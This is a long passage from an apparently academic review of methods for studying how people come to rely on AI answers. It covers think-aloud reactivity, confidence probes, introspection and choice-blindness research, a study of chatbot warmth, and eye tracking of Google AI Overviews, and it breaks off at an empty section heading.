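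A student who adds numbers in silence must still do the sum, so thinking aloud mostly puts into words what she would have done anyway. But someone who receives an answer from a chatbot can accept it with hardly any thought. If a researcher asks her to keep talking, she may reread the answer, compare it with what she knows and notice a problem. The instruction to talk may therefore create the thinking that the researcher meant to record.

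Thinking aloud could also make people rely more on AI advice. Talking takes up attention, as it seems to have done in Russo and colleagues' addition task, so a user may check the advice less. She may also fill a silence by reading the chatbot's explanation aloud, which would make it more familiar without testing whether it is true. A fair test has to allow for an increase in overreliance as well as a decrease.

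### Making people reflect on purpose

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance with interfaces that prompt people to reflect. One approach, cognitive forcing, comes from medicine and other safety-critical work, where a checklist or a rule about considering a second diagnosis can interrupt a hasty judgement. In an experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people made better decisions when they had to decide provisionally before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. A later experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, though people disliked the interfaces that worked best.

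Such methods don't always help. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical trainees. In ChatBench, having people answer alone before using the AI made little difference to their final accuracy.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to make people reflect on an AI's plan. They had 214 people review five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article, each shown with the plan the AI had followed. In three of the five, the researchers deliberately put the same error, such as a missing step, in both the plan and the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, answered the questions for their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. Accepting flawed work in the feedback counted as overreliance.

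One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to proceed. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered a step failing or changing accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither differed significantly from the control group.

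The experiment is therefore evidence that one kind of reflection can produce less overreliance than another, but it does not establish that either is better than leaving people alone. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value indicates. The 95 people in the two groups each made three judgements of flawed work, and the test appears to have treated all 285 judgements as independent.

An analysis in the paper's appendix is harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions and 52% for the control group, the opposite of the main result. It also reverses the order of all four groups and shows higher accuracy on flawed work than on sound work, while the unadjusted results show lower. The statistical model may have predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, which would explain these reversals.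 The analysis would then support the assumptions exercise, but Ghosh and colleagues report no such error.

They also ran think-aloud interviews with 12 other people. Both exercises led participants to look at steps of the plan they had skipped and to return to source documents they had barely read. Participants were already thinking aloud when they skipped those steps, which suggests that a question about a specific part of the AI's work prompts more checking than a general instruction to talk. However, they also saw the same tasks several times, which gave them more chances to look. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar evidence that asking users questions that make them reason about a language model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims.

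People sometimes explain their thinking to a chatbot without a researcher asking them to. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who put more of their reasoning into their messages did better when they later worked without the AI. In the board game Connect Four, the correlation was 0.18, and it stayed about the same after the researchers controlled for how much people wrote. But people chose what to write, so those with a better grasp of the game may have had more reasoning to share. The later scores also don't show whether people who shared more reasoning had accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

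If thinking aloud encourages reflection, it causes a problem for researchers who use it to evaluate an interface meant to do the same. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a text editor whose sidebar shows how closely a person's draft matches text from an AI. The researchers evaluated it with a think-aloud study, looking for moments when the sidebar influenced participants. A writer who notices that she has copied too much may have been prompted by the sidebar, by describing her choices aloud, or by both. Comparing these participants with others who think aloud while using the editor without the sidebar would isolate the sidebar's effect in that setting, but it might still work differently for people who write in silence.

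### What a confidence rating can change

Belief probes raise the same concern, since most of them ask how confident a person is. Double and Birney review several of their own experiments on such ratings. In one, students who rated their confidence after each pattern puzzle solved more puzzles than students who gave no ratings. In another, with older adults, giving ratings improved performance among people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened it among those who were not, even after allowing for differences in ability.

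They suspected that the question reminded people of what they already believed about themselves, and tested this by changing the question. In one version, people rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour. This had nothing to do with the puzzles, but the ratings still affected performance. The effect disappeared when the irrelevant question avoided the word "confident", and shrank when a question about the puzzles used "likely" instead.

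Results from other tasks are mixed. Ratings had no effect on general knowledge questions, and much of what people ask a chatbot is closer to these than to pattern puzzles. In a comparison of two studies of managers, those who gave ratings did better on easy puzzles but worse on hard ones. Ratings can also distort people's later judgments of their own performance. People who had rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task were less accurate than others at estimating afterwards how well they had done.

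None of these experiments included AI advice, but confidence and reliance are connected. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of people who answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. If a probe makes self-assured users more confident and insecure users less confident, the first group may reject more advice and the second may accept more. These effects could cancel out in the average but still change which users the AI misleads.

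To check whether an early probe has such effects, researchers can ask the question to a random half of participants before they see the AI's answer, and to everyone at the end. If the two halves accept the AI's mistakes equally often, the early probe probably did little harm. Asking "How likely is it that this answer is right?" seems safer than asking "How confident are you?".

### A test with three groups

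A direct test of thinking aloud would randomly assign people to three groups and give them the same questions and AI answers, including some deliberate errors. The first group would work in silence. The second would say whatever came to mind, and the third would also say why they accepted or rejected each answer. The third group is needed because Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that explaining one's reasons changes how one thinks, while simply reporting thoughts does not.

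The silent group has to resemble the others in everything except talking. All participants should know that the researchers are recording their screens and will see their mistakes. Otherwise, the talkers may be more careful just because they feel watched. The test could run online without an interviewer, as Wurgaft and colleagues' did, with software that reminds people to keep talking. The reminder should say only that, since a question such as "Are you sure?" would make the second group resemble the third.

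Researchers should first test the questions on people without AI, because many people in Kim and colleagues' experiment would have picked the wrong answer on their own. They should also include enough correct AI answers to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. If people who think aloud reject more of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, thinking aloud has made them warier but no better at spotting mistakes.

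The main measure would be the share of people who accept a seeded error. Suppose that 60% of the silent group does so and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% among the talkers. With one seeded error per person, a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

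The first two numbers are the standard values for that significance level and power. Three groups would need 1,155 people, or about 1,400 if the researchers corrected for comparing both talking groups with the silent one. With 16 people in each group, the usual size of a think-aloud study, a fall from 60% to 50% would be a difference of fewer than two people.

Giving each person several seeded errors would reduce the number of participants needed, but not in proportion to the number of errors, because someone who accepts one error is more likely to accept another. If each person judged four errors and the correlation between two judgements by the same person were 0.2, each group would need 385 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 4, or 154 people. But more errors also give people more chances to discover that the AI is unreliable, after which they may check everything. Comparing the groups on the first error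 alone would show whether they had differed from the start.

If only the group giving reasons accepted fewer errors than the silent group, researchers could keep using plain think-aloud as long as they didn't ask participants for reasons. If both talking groups accepted fewer, recordings of either kind would still help locate misunderstandings, but their error rates would underestimate those in ordinary use. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the margin of error excluded a drop of about ten percentage points.

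The researchers should also analyze everyone they assigned to a group, including people who hardly spoke. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded 99 of their 640 think-aloud participants because too many of their recordings contained nothing relevant, which made sense for a study of what people said. In a test of reactivity, the same rule would remove quiet people from the talking groups but leave them in the silent one. If quiet people are also more likely to accept answers without much thought, talking would seem to reduce overreliance even if it had no effect.

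## Do people know what led them to believe an answer?

Even if thinking aloud doesn't change a person's behaviour, she may be wrong about why she believed an answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe what caused their judgements. When asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement and report it as if they remembered it. A chatbot user who says "I believed it because it gave sources" may therefore be repeating a common theory about trust rather than reporting what convinced her.

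### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked about it directly.

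In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act friendly and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the friendly version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him claimed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

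People also named influences that had no detectable effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

To find out where such explanations come from, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long file about a job applicant and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgment.

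The readers' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both also matched the facts' actual effects, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. For the other three ratings, correlations between the readers' reports and the actual effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A chatbot researcher could apply the same test by asking people who had never seen the replies to guess what had swayed the users who had. But a match wouldn't prove that the users were guessing, because a user may remember a reason that is also obvious to outsiders.

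Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They didn't claim that people could never report such influences accurately.

Position may not have caused the shoppers' choices. According to a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would have led them to the rightmost one. A shopper who followed it could truthfully deny preferring things on the right, although she would still have left the rule out of her explanation. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision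 with the process of deciding. Someone might describe how she compared the stockings without knowing what had biased the comparison.

### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these results but thought the way participants were questioned had caused them. Participants could answer some questions without remembering anything. In one study, an experimenter told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. A participant could answer with a theory about herself, which takes less effort than recalling what she had thought.

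Other questions were about things the participants had never thought about. A student who saw only the warm teacher can't remember how she would have rated the cold one, because she never made that comparison. The experimenters could see the effect of warmth only by comparing two groups of students. Many studies also left a delay between the task and the question, which made guessing more likely.

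The delay can't explain the stocking result, since the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice. The point about attention explains it better, because a shopper could attend to the feel of each pair without ever considering whether its position mattered. But this reply also concedes a good deal to Nisbett and Wilson, since even a perfect think-aloud transcript would miss an influence that never enters a person's thoughts. Ericsson and Simon also acknowledged that, without new studies, they could only speculate about what participants had attended to.

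The two sides agree on much of what people can report. Ericsson and Simon quote a passage in which Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and have privileged knowledge of their sensations, evaluations and plans. People can also often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. The engineer from the earlier example can therefore say that she is looking at the figure of 28.0, that she thinks it is right and that she plans to check it. The two sides disagree about whether she can observe the process that made it seem right.

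Reports of plans can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule before placing each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

People can also accurately describe how they made a choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies of choices between options that differed in several ways, such as rented homes. They used computer models to infer each person's method from the choices and compared it with the person's own account. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view, because someone comparing homes has good reason to think about rent and location, more than a chatbot user has to think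 about a reply's tone.

### Defending a choice they hadn't made

In the stocking experiment, researchers could show that position affected the group but couldn't say which shoppers it had affected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals' false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

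Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw clearly different faces noticed at most 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness.

Most people readily explained the choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photos had been swapped found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it can't have been the reason for their original choice. Others described the face they had chosen. For example, one praised the woman's smile, though the woman in the photo now in front of them looked solemn. Many reasons,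 such as "nice eyes", could have applied to either face.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) analysed 391 explanations from a second experiment, in which 80 people noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Counts of word types and a statistical comparison of meaning found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. The team had encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers made the difference clearer. The fluency and detail of a chatbot user's explanation are therefore little guarantee that it is true.

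Critics question whether people who said nothing had missed the swap. A 2014 replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested 32 people with five swaps each. They immediately reported 16.9% of the swaps, close to the 13% in the original study. But after the researchers asked a general question about problems with the task, 24 of the 32 (75%) had reported at least one swap.

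The 75% is consistent with the original result because it is a share of people, while the 26% is a share of swaps. Most people can notice something wrong during an experiment even if most swaps go unnoticed. If each swap had an independent 26% chance of being noticed, about 78% of people would notice at least one of five (1 − 0.74⁵).

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, gives stronger evidence of unreported detection. It combines pupil size measurements with behavioural evidence and concludes that many participants detect the swap but don't necessarily report it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people who didn't object to an altered version of their own rating could reproduce the original as accurately as people who did, so their silence didn't mean they had forgotten it. Some participants may have gone along with what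 they took to be the experimenter's mistake and given explanations to be polite.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) also got a different result when they repeated the face experiment with an interview in which an expert helped participants describe some of their choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, they report that people who had this help detected the swap in 80% of cases. The team believes the guidance helped people recover thoughts they would otherwise have lost, but it may instead have made them more attentive. Either way, a researcher who used it with chatbot users might also help them catch errors they would normally miss.

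The criticism lowers the estimate of how many people fail to notice a swap, but people still gave false explanations. Someone who chooses a blonde woman and then explains the choice by praising her dark hair has given a false reason, even if they suspect a trick.

### A warm chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how people judge its answers, much as the teacher's warmth had affected how students judged his accent. They analysed data from 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with a reply from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shown above the options. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three, and the questions it got wrong varied between participants. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat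 tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot for the whole experiment. To make the warm replies, they had the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words. Each warm reply began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

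Participants could question the chatbot, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited. The table shows the estimated effect of warmth in log-odds, where a positive number means the warm chatbot made the outcome more likely.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 |
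| Agreement with right answers | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | .347 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | 0.15 | .225 |

An effect of 0.72 means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (95% interval about 1.1 to 3.9 times). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a mistake from the neutral chatbot would have had about a 67% chance of accepting one from the warm chatbot. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be much smaller.

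Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimate for right answers is almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so the data give little reason to think that warmth works differently on mistakes. It may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, which may be because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one, so if warmth persuaded them to accept the chatbot's answer instead, agreement would rise without accuracy falling.

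Yazan and colleagues also describe the effect of warmth on overreliance as indirect. Researchers usually use that word for an effect that works through an intermediate step, such as warmth increasing trust, which then increases agreement. Yazan and colleagues did not test any such step, and seem to mean that warmth changed agreement without significantly changing accuracy or how often people checked. Their estimates also adjust for participants' trust, confidence and views of how hard each question was for the chatbot, all of which they measured after people had seen its replies. If warmth changed any of these, the adjustment could hide or distort part of its effect.

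### Did participants name warmth as an influence?

After the task, all 199 participants answered an open question about how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Only seven mentioned its warmth. Three said it had increased their trust, including one who credited the chatbot's enthusiasm along with the information behind its sources. The other four described it negatively, and one complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

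Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people subconsciously. The low number is consistent with that, especially since participants had just rated how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were, which should have brought warmth to mind. But the researchers never asked directly whether warmth had affected anyone's answers. Participants with the neutral chatbot also had less warmth to mention. Others may have noticed the emojis and felt they helped, but left them out because checking facts seemed more respectable to write about. The question also covered all six answers at once, which encouraged participants to give the kind of general theory Ericsson and Simon warned about.

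Even asking participants directly whether warmth had influenced them would have left doubts. A participant who denied any influence might have been right, because an average difference between two groups doesn't show that warmth swayed everyone in one group. The four people who found the cheerfulness off-putting may also have been right about themselves.

The browser records are a better check on what participants said about their own behaviour. In their written answers, 115 people said they checked other sources only under certain conditions. But of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, which leaves only 54 who did so for some questions and not others. So at least 61 of the 115 must have visited such sites for every question or for none. Some of them may have been selective in their use of other AI tools or in how many pages they opened,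 and the extension could have missed a separate browser window. They may also have described a sensible policy that they didn't follow.

### Long explanations and misplaced confidence

People may also not recognise that the length of an answer influences them. Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States sets of 40 questions from MMLU, the test used in ChatBench, with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right (UC Irvine, 2025). When the answers came with the model's standard explanations, participants consistently overestimated its accuracy.

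Participants were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Length may therefore be part of why explanations persuaded people in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues added wording that reflected the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that users would correctly identify "I am not sure" as a reason for doubt, because it is a noticeable and obvious cause. Length is a less obvious cause, and a user swayed by it might say that the answer was thorough, which would be hard to distinguish from a judgement about its content.

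Steyvers and colleagues found both effects by changing the text and asking participants what they believed, without needing them to explain why.

### How to read a transcript

In a think-aloud transcript, remarks about what a person is reading or considering are good evidence of her attention, and remarks about what she believes are good evidence of her belief at that moment. But what she says about the cause of a belief is a hypothesis that needs a test.

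A participant who says "I am reading the second source" is giving a report of content. Her statement supports the claim that she was paying attention to the source, and a screen recording can confirm that the source was open. The statement doesn't show that she understood or believed what she read. Steps in reasoning, such as "My table has 24.8, so 28 looks too high", are also reports of content if she voices them as they occur.

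A participant who says "I think 28 is right" is reporting a belief. If the correct figure is 24.8 and she isn't just reading the reply aloud, she holds a false belief by the time she speaks. Her statement doesn't show when the belief began or whether the chatbot caused it. Establishing that requires an earlier belief probe and the saved reply. A researcher who later asks her about the belief should show her the answer she actually gave. If the researcher misremembers it, she may defend a figure she never accepted, as people in the face experiment defended photos they had rejected.

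A participant who says "I believed it because the website looked official" is making a claim about what caused her belief. Her remark suggests that she noticed the website and thinks official-looking sites deserve trust. To find out whether a site's appearance changes what people believe, researchers would have to show the same answer with different sites to randomly assigned groups. Even a clear result would describe the groups and wouldn't show what persuaded her. Her remark is stronger evidence if she made it before she settled on the answer, because she can't have invented it to justify a decision she hadn't yet made.

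Silence is harder to interpret than speech. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is relatively reliable only for what it "positively contains". They also found that people tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, so a gap in the recording may occur during the hardest thinking. An engineer who says nothing about a wrong figure may have doubted it but been too busy to say so, or she may have kept quiet because she assumed the researcher had approved the model's reply.

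A general question at the end, such as "Did anything in the replies seem wrong?", can recover some of these thoughts, as it did in Singapore. The researcher should ask it before any question that names the error, and should also ask it about replies that contain no error, because some people will look for a problem just to be helpful. If 40% of users report a problem after a wrong reply and 30% do after a correct one, most of the reported doubts probably come from the question.

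## Eye tracking on search pages with AI summaries

An eye tracker keeps recording when a participant falls silent. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) used one in *An Eye Tracking Study* to find out how people divide their attention between Google's AI Overviews and the ordinary links below them. Participants looked at the summary for almost twice as long as at all ten links combined. The study did not measure what participants believed afterwards, but a modified version could.

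### Ten searches in an empty room

Allawati and colleagues tested 36 people at RMIT University in Melbourne in late 2025. About three-quarters were under 29, and all had a university degree. Each person did the same ten tasks in random order. Each task began with a short story that gave a reason to search. In one, the participant regularly donates to charity, worries about giving less than others, and wants to know how much the average American gives each year. The participant then clicked a link to open a page of results for a query the researchers had chosen in advance.

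The pages were copies of real Google results from January 2025, with an AI Overview above ten links. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't change the query. The researchers removed the source links from Google's overviews because they caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment.

In pilot sessions, people took longer over the tasks when the researcher stayed in the room. In the main study, the researcher therefore left before the tasks began, and participants could call for help through a microphone. The slower pilot sessions hint at reactivity, though the pilots had only seven participants and the paper doesn't report their times. An interviewer who listens throughout a think-aloud session could also slow participants down.

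### From gaze samples to seconds

The researcher first calibrates the tracker by having each participant look at dots in known positions. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, a methods article, explains three measures of data quality. Accuracy is how far the recorded gaze is from the point the participant is looking at, precision is how much the samples scatter while the eye stays still, and data loss is the share of samples that are missing, such as during blinks. Allawati and colleagues required an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees and a precision of 0.15 to 0.3 degrees.

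Manufacturers' figures assume ideal conditions, so careful researchers check the calibration themselves. *Combined frequency-tagging EEG and eye-tracking measures*, a study of autism, had participants look at nine crosses in turn and measured the angle between each cross and the recorded gaze. Allawati and colleagues also showed a cross between pages to synchronise their recordings. Such a cross can also show whether the calibration has drifted during a session.

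Their tracker recorded 120 samples a second, or one every 8.3 milliseconds. Software has to sort such samples into fixations and saccades, the rapid jumps between fixations, and commonly does this by speed. *EyeLiveMetrics* (Hienert, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) assigns a sample to a fixation if the speed is below 30 degrees per second, which at 120 samples a second is a quarter of a degree between samples. Jitter of 0.3 degrees would exceed this even if the eye were still, so programs usually smooth the data first. They may also merge or discard some fixations afterwards. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, a study of four chatbot layouts, merged fixations less than 75 milliseconds and half a degree apart, and discarded any shorter than 60 milliseconds.

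The next step is to draw areas of interest. Allawati and colleagues used a program that read each element's position from the page's code and put a box around the summary and around each link with its snippet. This is much faster than drawing boxes by hand, but the boxes have to match what was on the screen at the time. Hienert and colleagues note that many pages load new content after they open, which can make a saved copy misleading. A chatbot reply that appears word by word would cause the same problem.

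Finally, the software adds up the time of the fixations in each box to get the total looking time, often called dwell time. Every earlier step affects this total, yet many papers leave out the details needed to judge it. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found that only five of 23 studies gave numerical limits for acceptable data, while ten gave no clearly reproducible rule.

### What people looked at

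Participants looked at each results page for about 46 seconds on average. The table shows how the summary and the links compared.

| Average | AI summary | Ten links together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time per page | 27.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Saccade time per page | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Saccade length | 143 pixels | 163 pixels |
| Fixation time per word of text | 170 ms | 34 ms |
| Pupil size relative to baseline | −0.18 | −0.19 |

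Allawati and colleagues compared each person's times with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits skewed data such as these. The differences in fixation time and saccade time were significant (p < .05), but the paper does not give the test statistics. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval of about 6 to 19 seconds for the 12.5-second difference in fixation time, assuming that the time a person spent on the summary was unrelated to the time they spent on the links.

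The gap between time spent looking at the summary and at the links varied with the type of task. When people had to find a fact, they looked at the summary for 32.9 seconds and the links for 13.5 (p < .001). For tasks that required analysis, the times were 26.0 and 14.1 seconds (p < .001). For tasks that required understanding a topic, they were 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was not significant (p = .127). The ten tasks were unevenly divided among these types, so a few unusual topics could explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, people look at the links least, relative to the summary, when they want a single fact, which a summary can easily get wrong.

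About 44% of each page was visible without scrolling. Over all ten tasks, the average participant spent 340 seconds looking at this part and 82 seconds looking at the rest. Fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so people made roughly four times as many in the visible part. They did scroll, and 25 of the 36 looked at the tenth link at least once. Links further down the list got steadily fewer clicks (rank correlation of magnitude 0.94, p = .0001). Allawati and colleagues conclude that people still read the links much as they did before AI summaries.

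### Correcting for size and position

People may look at an area longer simply because it is larger. In this study, however, the links took up 2.7 times as much of the page as the summary and contained 2.8 times as many words. Dividing fixation time by the number of words therefore widens the summary's lead from about two to one to five to one. At 170 milliseconds per word, reading the whole summary once would mean reading about 350 words a minute, which is fast, so many participants probably skipped parts of it.

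The time spent per word on individual links falls from 99.5 milliseconds for the first link to between 36 and 54 for the last five. The figure for the whole list is 34, which is lower than for any single link and so can't be an ordinary average of them. Each link's figure probably leaves out people who never looked at that link. If so, the lower links received even less attention than their figures suggest.

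Counting words doesn't correct for position. The summary was at the top of every page, where people tend to look anyway. Allawati and colleagues suspect that interest also played a part, because an earlier study by Buscher and colleagues found that people gave the first ordinary result more attention than the ads above it. That is evidence that position doesn't explain everything, though people may have learned to skip ads in particular.

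Allawati and colleagues also compared their results with a 2020 experiment by Wu and colleagues. The first link received 31% of fixation time when the page had only links, 20% when a short answer appeared above them, and 9% when an AI summary did. The two studies had different participants and page designs, so the summaries may not have caused all of the drop from 20% to 9%.

A better test would randomly vary where the same text appears and how it is labeled. Li and Aral varied the label by showing people identical information from Google's AI Overviews as either an AI answer or ordinary search results, but they didn't use eye tracking. Tracking gaze in such an experiment would show whether the label itself attracts attention.

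### Pupils, engagement and trust

Pupils widen with mental effort, but also with interest and in dim light. Allawati and colleagues found that average pupil size was almost the same for the summary and the links. Pupils were slightly wider on the summary when people had said they were interested in, familiar with or curious about the topic. These correlations (0.17 to 0.18) were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The researchers suggest that summaries may place a different mental load on readers, but interest would explain the result at least as well.

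People looked at the links longer when they rated the results as less relevant (−0.33, the largest correlation with their ratings). They may have had to search harder when nothing on the page answered the question.

Allawati and colleagues conclude that people engage more with AI summaries than with links, by which they mean that people look at the summaries longer. Their engagement questionnaire can't be used to compare the two because participants rated the whole page once, after all ten tasks. The average score was 3.58 out of 5. Perceived usability scored highest (4.19), followed by reward (3.90), aesthetic appeal (3.13) and focused attention (3.09). None of these scores was significantly related to any gaze measure.

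Looking longer at the summaries didn't mean trusting them more. Of 33 people who answered an open question, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the summaries more, and six had mixed or equal views. Four complained that the summaries cited no sources. Google's original summaries did cite sources, so the experiment probably caused some of this distrust. Eight people said summaries need to be checked, and some said they had used the links to do so.

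### A block, a line or a word

The accuracy of the tracker limits what a study can learn about a single misleading phrase. Participants sat 65 cm from the screen. The distance on the screen between the true and recorded gaze is

offset = viewing distance × tan(error angle)

An error of 0.5 degrees gives 65 × 0.0087, or about 0.57 cm, and an error of 0.8 degrees gives 65 × 0.0140, or about 0.91 cm.

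An error of this size matters much more for a line of text than for a summary several centimetres tall, unless the gaze is near the summary's edge. On a 27-inch monitor that is 1,920 pixels wide, like the one in the study of chatbot layouts, lines spaced 24 pixels apart are about 0.75 cm apart. If a person looks at the middle of a line, a vertical error of more than 0.37 cm puts the recorded gaze closer to the line above or below. Both 0.57 and 0.91 cm exceed that. Horizontal errors cause a similar problem for words, since a word as short as "not" may be only 0.7 cm wide.

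Averaging more samples reduces random scatter but doesn't correct a calibration error. If the calibration places every sample 0.6 cm too low, their average is also 0.6 cm too low.

Kaltenberger, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sure About That Line?*, measured how often assigning each fixation to the nearest line of text matched the line chosen by human correctors. They used recordings of adults and children reading short passages with lines 64 pixels apart, taken by a laboratory tracker at 1,000 samples a second. The assignments matched 93.5% of the time. When the researchers degraded the data to imitate a webcam, agreement fell to 67.4%.

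Their software does better by also using what is known about reading. It starts with an 85% chance that the reader will stay on the same line and a 10% chance that they will move to the next, and updates these odds when the eye makes a long, fast sweep. This raised agreement to as much as 97.8% on the original data and 78.5% on the degraded data. These assumptions may work less well when someone skims a summary for a number, because their eyes may not follow the lines.

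In the earlier example of the engineer who mistakes a figure per short ton for one per metric ton, a tracker like the one in Melbourne could show that she spent 12 seconds on the summary and never scrolled down to a table of units. It usually couldn't show whether she looked at the words "per short ton" or at the line above them, so a researcher couldn't conclude from the recording that she had missed those words.

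Researchers can enlarge and space out text to allow for the tracker's error. To keep an error of 0.91 cm from crossing into the next line, lines must be at least 1.8 cm apart, or about 58 pixels on that monitor. Hienert and colleagues used type 48 pixels high to test a browser plugin that assigns gaze to individual words. Its measurements correlated with those of a commercial program at 0.96 or higher. But both programs processed the same gaze coordinates, so these correlations don't measure the tracker's own error.

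Large type fits less of the reply on the screen, so people must scroll more. A less intrusive option is to put the critical sentence in its own paragraph, with space around it. The researcher could then treat the paragraph as one area and give the correct version of the reply the same layout. Even a perfect tracker could not always show whether someone had read a word, because skilled readers often take in short words without fixating them.

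### Chatbot replies and other search studies

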